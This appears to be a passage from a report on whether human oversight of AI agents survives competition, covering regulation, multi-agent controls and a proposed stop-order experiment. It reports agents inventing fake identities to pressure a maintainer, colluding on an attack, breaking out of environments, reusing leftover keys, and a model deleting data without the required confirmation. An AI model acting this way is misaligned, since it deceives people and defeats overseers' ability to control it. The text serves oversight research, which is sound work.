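In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

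The maintainer didn't oversee the agent and couldn't have switched it off, but nothing could enter the project without the maintainer's approval, so refusing was enough to keep the agent's code out. In Anthropic's test of people who approve an agent's commands, only 13.6 per cent refused the dangerous one. That may be partly because the participants were approving the actions of their own assistant, whereas maintainers usually expect strangers to send them bad code. We can't tell from one refusal how often other maintainers would refuse, especially when a dozen convincing strangers all seem to want the change.

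AISI responded much faster than OpenAI. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI detected the activity on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers, contained it within about an hour, and then ended the tests. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The maintainer had to deal with the agent alone before AISI acted.

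### Does individual safety add up?

In their survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this claim, because the agents weren't safe individually. Many knew that the attack was forbidden and joined in anyway, and as early as May single agents had tried to break out of their environment without help.

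The incident does show that a group of agents can be more dangerous than any one of its members. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, so that the others could learn from the results. A test of one isolated agent would never reveal this behaviour, because the agent would have no others to help.

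Numbers matter too. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would find and share a way to attack another company, and that a developer runs 20,000 agents that behave independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000,

or about 86 per cent. A developer who tested 100 agents beforehand would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. And once one agent has shared its discovery, hundreds of others that could never have made it can use it.

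Making each agent safer would still have helped a great deal. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. If the risk in the example fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the chance of at least one such agent would drop from 86 to about 2 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the result suggests that much of the danger came from how it had set up the individual agents.

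AISI's results are similar. One model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents worked together across runs. The fake identities made one agent look like many. Knight's loss likewise came from a fault in one firm's system, which a correct installation would have prevented.

Evidence from older, simpler algorithms better supports Hammond and colleagues. In the flash crash, the firms that paused their systems were following sensible safety rules, but because they paused together, some shares had almost no buyers. In the German petrol market, a station's margins rose after it adopted the software only if its rival adopted it too. An inspector who tested one station's algorithm by itself might have found no problem.

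## Legal duties and technical arrangements meant to keep a human in charge

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems a legal duty, although the duty doesn't apply yet. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop it safely, using a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

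These duties help an overseer learn what a system is doing and put her orders into effect, but they don't reduce what her firm loses if she stops it.

Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the kettle retailer's pricing agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many aren't high-risk. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort agents by what they do in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that processes invoices becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

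In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to amendments that delay the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### When agents hand work to other agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents badly because it assumes that regulators can tell where a system begins and ends, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. Suppose a recruiter's agent, which Article 14 covers, asks another company's agent to check candidates' references, and that agent passes some of the checks to a third. The recruiter can halt her own agent, but the checks continue. Each company might be able to oversee its own part without anyone being able to oversee the whole process, which Gardhouse and colleagues call a problem of "many hands". They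 also see a conflict in requiring people to oversee systems that companies build to work largely on their own.

One reply is that Article 14 only sets the goal and technical standards can specify when a person must be able to intervene. For example, a standard might require an agent to wait for approval before sending a candidate's details to another firm's agent. Nannini and colleagues expect a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, to deal with systems that carry out many steps without approval, because Article 14 can't work for such systems otherwise.

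The reply is reasonable in principle, but it relies on a standard that was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. The standards bodies hoped to complete their work by the end of that year. The Future Society, a policy organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, has predicted that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Even a good standard would leave a gap in the recruiter's case if the other two agents weren't high-risk, because Article 14 wouldn't require their providers to build in a point where anyone could intervene.

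The Act may effectively ban some agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

AI companies, researchers and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and developed ten voluntary principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, because they can't approve every action in a long chain. How closely they intervene should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They can approve actions beforehand, monitor the agent, review its work in batches, or use other AI systems to help. The Singapore government's own framework lists four occasions for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any limit the user has set.

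The Singapore principle allows an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable. That makes sense for routine work, but reliable behaviour in a calm market doesn't show how an agent will behave in a price war. When agents from several organisations work together, the principle makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping oversight consistent. Four competing kettle sellers may have no such software, which would leave nobody with that responsibility.

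### One purchase and three agents

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can apply any control. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share rules, but each controls only its own agents. A single purchase can involve both kinds of governance.

Suppose the kettle retailer's manager tells a planning agent to buy stock and gives it a budget of £20,000. The planning agent passes the job to a buying agent, which also belongs to the retailer. The buying agent then negotiates with a wholesaler's sales agent in a marketplace that both firms have joined. At 2 p.m. the manager realises that she meant £10,000 and lowers the limit. But the buying agent last checked its limit at noon, and at 3 p.m. it orders 1,000 kettles at £20 each. (The error comes from an example by Reid and colleagues, in which a company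 buying server hardware authorises $20,000 instead of $10,000.)

The table shows what six controls could do before and after the wholesaler's agent accepts the order.

| Control | Before the order is accepted | After the order is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Restrict what the retailer's agents can buy, and from whom | Can prevent further orders, but not this one |
| Spending cap | Blocks an order above the limit | Can block payment, but the retailer may then break its contract |
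| Approval point | Lets the manager reject the terms | Too late |
| Identity records | Show the wholesaler whom the buying agent acts for | Help to establish who authorised the order |
| Enforced stop | Halts the retailer's two agents | Leaves the wholesaler's agent running |
| Reversal | The manager deletes the draft order | Needs the wholesaler's consent or a right to cancel |

Limited permissions would not have prevented this mistake, because the buying agent had permission to buy kettles, but they would still be useful if something else went wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the authority that the next one needs. They also warn of the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to do something for another agent that lacks them. If the planning agent can't make payments but the buying agent pays whenever the planning agent asks, the restriction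 has no effect.

A spending cap would have caught the mistake, but only if the retailer's software checked the current limit at the moment of ordering. The cap also has to apply to total spending, because three orders of £9,000 would each fall under a £10,000 limit but together cost £27,000. And it has to cover commitments as well as payments, since an agent can order on 30 days' credit before any money leaves the account.

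If the manager had to approve large orders, she would have seen the £20,000 figure before the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest that both firms' agents first set out the terms in a fixed format. Doing so could also reveal a misunderstanding, for example if the buying agent was ordering 500 kettles and the wholesaler's agent was selling 500 boxes of two.

Suppose instead that the manager learns of the order at 3.05 p.m. and shuts down the planning agent. The buying agent may continue unless the shutdown passes down the chain or its permissions expire. Even if both stop, the wholesaler's agent has already reserved the kettles and booked a lorry. Reid and colleagues call this *cross-boundary irreversibility*. Once an agent has committed its firm to another organisation, the firm can't undo the commitment without the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which work at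 human speed.

Identity records help with the dispute. Each agent needs its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it, and the two firms need compatible records. If each firm signs its own records, it can't quietly change them later. A signature shows that the firm stood by the record, but it doesn't show that the record is true.

The marketplace could give the manager more power than any of her own controls do. If its rules made every deal binding only after 24 hours, which Reid and colleagues call a *clearance period*, she could cancel at 3.05 p.m. without asking the wholesaler. The delay would have to apply to everyone. If it were optional, a wholesaler would prefer buyers who gave up the right to cancel, and a retailer who kept it might have to pay more. Trading halts on stock exchanges avoid the same problem by stopping all firms at once.

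In an open environment without common rules, nobody can impose a clearance period. Reid and colleagues advise firms in such environments to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A firm can restrict its own agent to narrow tasks, or it can join voluntary schemes that check agents' identities and reputations, though these schemes are still immature.

Researchers have tested only parts of this arrangement. Munirathinam's enforced stop worked in all 120 runs, but each run involved a single agent. In Anthropic's test of approvals, most people accepted a dangerous command. In practice, AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work in a shared environment, banned an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model after it had spread false information for months. Reid and colleagues point out that such a ban comes after the damage and works only on the operator's own platform. Firms can already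 use established identity technology to link agents to accountable people. The report lists clearance periods for agents' deals, shutdowns that pass down a chain, and signed records shared between firms as possible controls, but includes no tests of how well they work.

### Answering for another agent's work

The wholesaler's agent might in turn hire a haulier's agent to deliver the kettles. The retailer has no contract with the haulier and may not know that it exists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how responsibility could pass along such a chain.

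Under this framework, the wholesaler's agent would check the haulier's work and send the retailer a signed report. The retailer would check whether the wholesaler was good at monitoring, perhaps by relying on a certificate from an independent body, but wouldn't monitor the haulier directly. Liability would follow the contracts, so if the haulier lost the kettles, the retailer would claim from the wholesaler, and the wholesaler from the haulier.

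The framework also lets an agent delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent has to split the task into parts that people or software can check. "Deliver 500 working kettles by Friday" passes this test, but "get a good price" doesn't, as the sale of the broken bike in Anthropic's market showed.

In a long chain, the person at the start can't check everyone further down. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens after that point or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. The wholesaler's agent, for instance, could guarantee the delivery or ask for approval of the haulier. An agent has no money of its own, so a company would have to back the guarantee.

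If the agent asks, a person makes the decision; if it accepts liability, the retailer can recover its money but can't stop the lorry. Accepting liability is faster, so competing firms would probably choose it whenever they could afford to. A firebreak could then ensure that someone pays for mistakes without giving anyone more power to prevent them.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in competitive markets to skip expensive safety checks in order to win on price or speed. They propose "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. This is the same remedy as the shared rule in the game between two firms.

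Another part of the framework could backfire under competition. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, software would cancel its permissions along the whole chain, which could stop a faulty agent within seconds. But Tomašev and colleagues list false complaints among the possible attacks, since a firm could use them to drive a competitor's agent out of the market. A rival could shut down the retailer's agents with false complaints instead of a false stop order. The retailer would need a quick way to restore them, and software would have to tell the retailer's request from one made by a dishonest firm whose agent really was faulty.

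### Two agents that can each prevent a harm

A designer can divide up decisions so that, for any harm, several agents are each able to prevent it, instead of following responsibility along a chain. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study when this is possible. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

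Suppose the retailer receives a fraudulent invoice. A first agent can pay it or pass it to a second, which can pay or reject it. If the first agent pays, neither is responsible in this sense. The first could not guarantee that the invoice would go unpaid, because the second might have paid it, and the second never had a choice. Mohsen and Naumov call this a *responsibility gap*. Most people would blame the agent that paid. The paper also considers a broader kind of responsibility for choices that make a harm unavoidable.

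The retailer can close the gap by requiring both agents to approve every payment. If the invoice is then paid, either agent could have prevented the payment by refusing, so both are responsible. A process has *peer k-oversight* if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so the retailer's process now has peer 2-oversight.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if dividing the decisions among some number of agents can give k-oversight, dividing them among only k agents can too. In their example, a company has six factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. The company could give each of three agents control of two factories in a way that makes two agents responsible whenever fish die. But it can get the same result with two agents, one controlling factories 1 to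 3 and the other controlling factories 4 to 6.

The first agent can put one load into each lake. Only two of the other three factories border any given lake, so no lake can receive more than 1 + 2 = 3 loads, and the fish survive whatever the second agent does. The second agent can protect the fish the same way. So if the fish die, each agent had a sure way to save them and didn't use it. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

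The theorem covers what agents are able to prevent, but not how often they will prevent it. Suppose each of the retailer's two agents wrongly approves 5 per cent of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25 per cent of fraudulent invoices get past both. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, 5 per cent do, even though both arrangements have peer 2-oversight. Two vetoes also create two chances of rejecting a genuine invoice.

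The model doesn't require a human, but a person could be one of the k agents. The manager could approve payments alongside one AI agent, if she had the power to refuse and enough time to review them. The retailer can make this change because it controls both approvals. It can't redistribute the decisions of the wholesaler's agent, so peer oversight best suits agents controlled by one organization. The result is a mathematical proof, and it would take experiments to find out whether real agents would catch each other's mistakes.

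### Human judgment over weapons

Armed forces face a similar question about what counts as a human decision. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The weapons must also break off an attack, or get further input from an operator, if they can't complete it as commanders and operators intended.

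People disagree about whether an officer exercises judgment when she approves a target that a machine has recommended. Some argue that she does, because she can refuse, she remains answerable under the laws of war, and commanders have always relied on intelligence that others collected. Others argue that an officer with a few seconds and no other source of information can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about delegation in general, warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people have no meaningful control and are there only to take the blame.

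The second argument seems stronger when time is short. An officer's approval is weak evidence of human control unless she had the time and information to reach a different conclusion. A rule could guarantee her ten minutes to review the evidence, but a commander facing a faster enemy would soon ask for an exception.

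## How to test whether human authority survives competition

Few experiments on AI agents include both rivals and an overseer who tells them to stop. Anthropic had three agents fight over a server, but nobody ordered them to stop. Munirathinam did give agents stop orders, though in a setting where no rival stood to gain if they obeyed. It would not be hard to combine the two designs, and until someone does, nobody can say how often an agent would obey a stop order during a price war.

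### What developers test now

A model's system card would be a natural place to report such a test. But Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that the only multi-agent evaluations in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. He missed at least one, because Anthropic had already reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 how well a team of agents found information online. That test also measured capability, so it supports his main point.

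In the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic had copies of the model work together on hard web searches and on rebuilding computer programs. A team of ten answered 93.6 per cent of the search questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent, and worked 5.9 times as fast as one agent with a large budget. A customer can use these figures to decide whether a team is worth paying for, but they don't show whether the team would stop if asked, because nobody asked it to. One arrangement did include a stop control, but it belonged to a lead agent instead of a person, and the lead agent could use it to delete the agents it had created.

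The same card introduces a measure closer to human authority, *approval-gate bypass*, which is how often a model takes an action that needs a person's approval without getting it. Two AI models put Opus 5 through about 3,200 investigations, and Mythos 5 scored the results. Opus 5 did at least as well as earlier models, within the margin of error. But the scores average over very different situations, so they can't show whether the model bypasses approval more often under pressure from a rival.

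The card also describes a case that a simple count of refusals might miss. Opus 5 received a reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting any data. The model quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs.

Some evaluations cover harmful cooperation between agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, includes collusion as one of seven areas of risk. But testing for collusion isn't enough to tell whether agents will obey an overseer, because they may ignore her without colluding, or collude but stop when she tells them to.

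### The Cooperative AI Foundation's agenda

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, published in June 2026, offers grants of up to $1 million each for research on agents deployed by many parties. The grants cover test environments, the behaviour of groups of agents, the infrastructure that agents use to identify and trust each other, and oversight.

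The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* calls the lack of realistic, reproducible environments the first major bottleneck, because without them it is hard to compare results in the other three research areas. The foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* says that a good environment should be large, realistic, safe and reproducible, and that researchers should be able to say when its results apply to the outside world.

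Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents access to the open internet in July 2026, which made its tests more realistic but also let the agents act against real people. A closed copy of the internet would be safer, but an agent might realize it is being tested, for example because nobody replies to its emails.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* asks for ways to test whether groups of agents develop dangerous abilities that their members lack, such as "coordination to resist modification or shutdown." The foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* asks for tools that trace a failure to particular agents, displays that help overseers understand a large group, and limits on how fast agents can act.

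None of these lists includes what an overseer loses by stopping her agent while its rivals continue. A display that shows the pricing manager everything would not help if she would still lose too much by acting on what she saw.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and nobody is known to have run it. Three agents each run a shop for four hours in a simulated online market with no connection to the real internet. They can change prices, order stock, write scripts and email one another. After an hour, when plenty of work remains, an overseer tells one or more of them to stop.

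The experimenters vary three things:

- **Goals.** In the rival version, all three shops sell the same kettle, and each agent tries to maximise its own shop's profit. In the compatible version, the shops sell kettles, lamps and towels to separate customers, so no shop gains at another's expense.
- **Principals.** Either one company owns all three shops, or three companies own one each.
- **Reach of the order.** The stop order goes either to one agent or to all three. If the shops have different owners, each owner's overseer sends the order to her own agent at the same moment.

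This gives eight conditions, and the agents' instructions should otherwise be as similar as possible across them. The order should also tell each agent whether the others have received it, because an agent that thinks its rivals will carry on has the same reason to disobey even if they actually stop.

Different results would call for different responses. If agents disobeyed more often only when they had to stop alone, halting the whole market might solve the problem. If rivals disobeyed just as often when everyone had to stop, the market's operator would need a way to force them to stop. If disobedience rose only when the shops had different owners, the experimenters could check whether agents doubted who had sent the order.

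For the main comparison, an agent counts as obeying if it takes no further action towards its goal after the order reaches it. The experimenters would record five other measures that together cover the four conditions of final authority.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| What the overseer knew | Compare the agents' reports to her with the market's own log |
| Delay before halting | Time from the order's arrival to the agent's last action |
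| Actions after the order | Count them, and note what each one cost or committed the shop to |
| Effects left standing | Ten minutes later, list running scripts, binding orders and prices still in force |
| Cost of stopping | Compare the shop's profit with its profit in matching runs without an order |

Suppose an overseer orders the agent to stop at 2 p.m., and the agent replies within 20 seconds that it has stopped. It then cuts prices twice more, the last time at 2.03. A script it wrote earlier keeps matching a rival's prices until the experimenters end it at 2.13. The shop must still pay for 200 kettles, and it earns £500 less than in the comparison runs. A test that relied on the agent's reply would count this run as a success.

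Runs without a stop order also help catch measurement errors. Munirathinam at first searched the agents' messages for words such as "recuse" to see whether they had noticed his signal. One agent that had received no signal seemed to mention it because the test account's name contained the same word, so he dropped the word from his search.

The overseer should also answer the agents' questions. TechRepublic warns that if an agent has a hard business target and no effective way to raise problems, it may learn that objections don't change anything. If nobody answers the agents during the experiment, they might ignore the stop order for that reason rather than because of competition.

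A later version of the test could have another agent urge the others to ignore the order. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other in the Hugging Face attack partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Agents trained this way might obey an overseer when alone but side with the group when it disagrees with the overseer.

### How many runs it would take

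Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Testing whether people can do so reliably requires measuring how often they succeed, which small experiments do poorly.

Suppose 95 per cent of agents obey when their goals are compatible, and the experimenters want to be able to detect a fall to 85 per cent under rivalry. They accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding this one if it exists. The standard formula for the number of independent agents in each condition is

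n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of obedience, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.85, the answer is about 138.

Munirathinam tested each way of delivering his halt message in 20 runs. That was enough to show that his agents acknowledged the message only when it came through the conversation, but samples of that size would detect a drop in a rate from 95 to 85 per cent only about one time in five.

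The three agents in a run aren't independent, because they share a market and copies of one model tend to choose alike. If the correlation between their outcomes is ρ and there are m agents per run, the required number of agents grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three agents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so each condition needs 276 agents, or 92 runs. This correlation is substantial: if 15 per cent of agents disobey overall, then once one agent in a run has disobeyed, any given other agent in that run has a 57.5 per cent chance of doing so too. The true correlation is unknown, so the experimenters should estimate it in a small trial first. The number of runs needed per condition ranges from 46 if the correlation is zero to 138 if the agents are perfect copies.

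The figure of 92 runs assumes that all three agents receive the order. When only one receives it, each run provides one test of obedience, so the condition needs 138 runs. Four conditions of each kind need 4 × 92 + 4 × 138 = 920 runs for one model, plus the runs without an order. To measure only the average effect of rivalry, experimenters could combine conditions and use about 230 runs. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model in its server experiment, so a large developer could run even the full version.

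Even if the experiment found no difference, rivalry might still reduce obedience. With 138 independent agents in each condition and 95 per cent obedience in both, the results would be compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points.

A perfect record can also mislead. Suppose agents obey in all of 300 independent runs. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be

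(1 − 0.01)^300,

or about 4.9 per cent. The result is therefore only just surprising enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A company that sent 1,000 stop orders a year could still expect nearly ten failures. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The 300 runs also have to differ from one another, because repeating one scenario 300 times shows only how the model behaves in that scenario. The experimenters should vary the products, prices, wording and timing, since a model that always obeys one version of the order might ignore another.

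### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may obey because it thinks someone is watching, or disobey because it thinks no real shop will be harmed. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 mentioned being tested less often than earlier models did. Anthropic doesn't know why, and points out that a model may consider things it never writes down. This is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 believed the scenarios were real.

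The proposed experiment has some protection against the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because it compares two versions of the same simulation. If suspicion raises obedience equally in both, the difference between them may be accurate even if both rates are too high. But a price war with three eager sellers might look more artificial than three quiet shops. The experimenters could check by showing the model records from both versions afterwards and asking which ones look real. Including records of actual price changes and supplier emails would make the simulation more convincing.

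Simulated money may affect the result less than expected, since an agent doesn't keep the profit from a real shop either. But a simulation has no real customers to hurt. An agent that would restrain itself in a real market to protect customers might not do so in the simulation, and the test would then make it look worse than it is.

Even a convincing simulation tests only one setup. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a result is specific to the combination of a model, its software, its environment, and the person or institution that delegates the work. They give the example of a programming agent whose results depended on the design of its commands as well as on the model. By the same reasoning, a finding that Opus 5 obeys 95 per cent of the time in one simulated market would be weak evidence of how a different model would behave in that market,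 or how Opus 5 would behave with different tools.

The experimenters should therefore repeat the study with several companies' models, and with different models in the same market, since real competitors won't all use the same one. The full design would take 4,600 runs for five models. The results would go out of date quickly, because companies release new models so often. Anthropic alone released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 between May and July 2026. Developers could run the smaller version on each new model, and the full version only when the smaller one shows a change in obedience.

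### Overseers with something to lose

To find out whether people would order an agent to stop in time, researchers need to put people in charge and give them a lot to lose by stopping it. A simulated overseer can't test this because it always sends the order on time.

Suppose each participant supervises an agent that runs a shop. Halfway through, the agent starts falsely telling customers that stock is about to run out. This breaks a rule the participant has agreed to enforce, but it raises the shop's profit. Half the participants receive a fixed £20. The other half receive £10 plus a share of the profit, which is worth £10 if they let the agent continue and £4 if they stop it. The researchers also vary whether participants have 30 seconds or ten minutes to decide, and whether rival shops stop too.

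The researchers should ask participants what they thought the agent was doing. A better alarm would help those who missed the lie, but participants who saw it and wanted the extra £6 would need to be paid differently.

If profit-sharing reduced the share of people who stopped the agent from 60 to 40 per cent, the study would need 95 people in each group by the same formula. Such a study could establish that money or time pressure changes how people use a working stop button, but not how a senior manager would behave with her job and millions of pounds at stake. Recruiting people who manage real shops would help with this.

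*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with far higher imagined stakes. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it four times, each time asking participants, acting as a committee of the National Security Council, to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Exercises like this can reveal what officials want to know and where they disagree. But four runs are too few to estimate how often a group would decide in time, and participants faced no real consequences for deciding badly.

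### Stop drills in working systems

A company can also test its own agents by stopping them during real work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The company tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. The article recommends testing agents while they work as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does.

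In a drill, the overseer could first send a stop order and record how many agents obey. Engineers could then enforce the stop and look for anything that survived it, such as a script, a second agent or a working password. This check matters because OpenAI's agents regained access to its systems in July 2026 with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

The SANS Institute, which trains computer security staff, suggests questions that an organisation can answer only by trying: how long it would take to replace every credential, when staff last did so "for real rather than on paper", and whether anyone would receive an alert within an hour on a Saturday.

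A successful drill shows that the company could stop its agents that day, but it is weaker evidence of how often stopping will work. A company that holds monthly drills for two years without a failure has only 24 results, which are compatible with a failure rate of almost 12 per cent. It might also choose quiet mornings, when stopping costs little and everyone is at their desk. Random timing would be a better test, but the kettle shop would sometimes have to close on a busy Saturday while its rivals stayed open. A marketplace could reduce that cost by having all its sellers hold the drill at the same time.

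### Changes in the rules

Drills and experiments can't show what a law does to a whole industry. Researchers can sometimes learn this from a *natural experiment*, in which a rule changes for some firms and not for others. The EU's delayed duties on human oversight may provide one, because they will apply to systems in the eight listed areas eight months before they apply to systems in regulated products.

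Suppose firms in the listed areas halt a faulty agent within an hour in 50 per cent of cases before the rule and 70 per cent afterwards. Over the same months, the rate for firms that make regulated products rises from 50 to 58 per cent. This 8-point rise suggests how much the first group would have improved without the rule, so the estimated effect is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points.

This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, which may not be true of a school's grading agent and a machine's safety controls. Some firms will also comply early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Few agents in either group may face direct competition, so the comparison might be of little use for understanding price wars.

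Researchers would also need records from before the rule changed. The German petrol study used a public database of price changes, but no comparable record of stop orders seems to exist. Firms have little reason to voluntarily disclose how often their stop orders fail.

A marketplace could test whether human authority survives competition by giving buyers 24 hours to cancel any deal in randomly chosen product categories. Because the choice is random, these categories would be unlikely to differ from the rest in some other important way. The test would show, for that marketplace only, how often buyers used the extra time to overrule their agents and whether prices rose as a result.

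### Independent investigations

When agents cause serious harm, investigators can study pressures that nobody would create on purpose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and have outsiders lead or thoroughly review the investigations of the worst ones. METR later helped to examine the attack on Hugging Face.

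Investigators would ask which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people, colluded with each other, or would have gone further in different circumstances. They would also try to find what in training caused the behaviour. METR says this requires complete records, interviews with staff, the ability to search the training data, and permission to run the models. A full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the three outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI.

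An investigation can show how an overseer lost control in one case, and sometimes which decision would have prevented it, but not how common such cases are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times agents did similar work without trouble. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

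Investigators with permission to run the models could test what might have happened. They could rebuild the OpenAI agents' message board on an isolated network, let hundreds of agents begin the same impossible tasks, and post a stop order from an identified staff member. In other runs, they could send the same order to each agent separately. If agents obeyed the order when it came separately but ignored it on the board, the problem would lie partly in how the order reached them.
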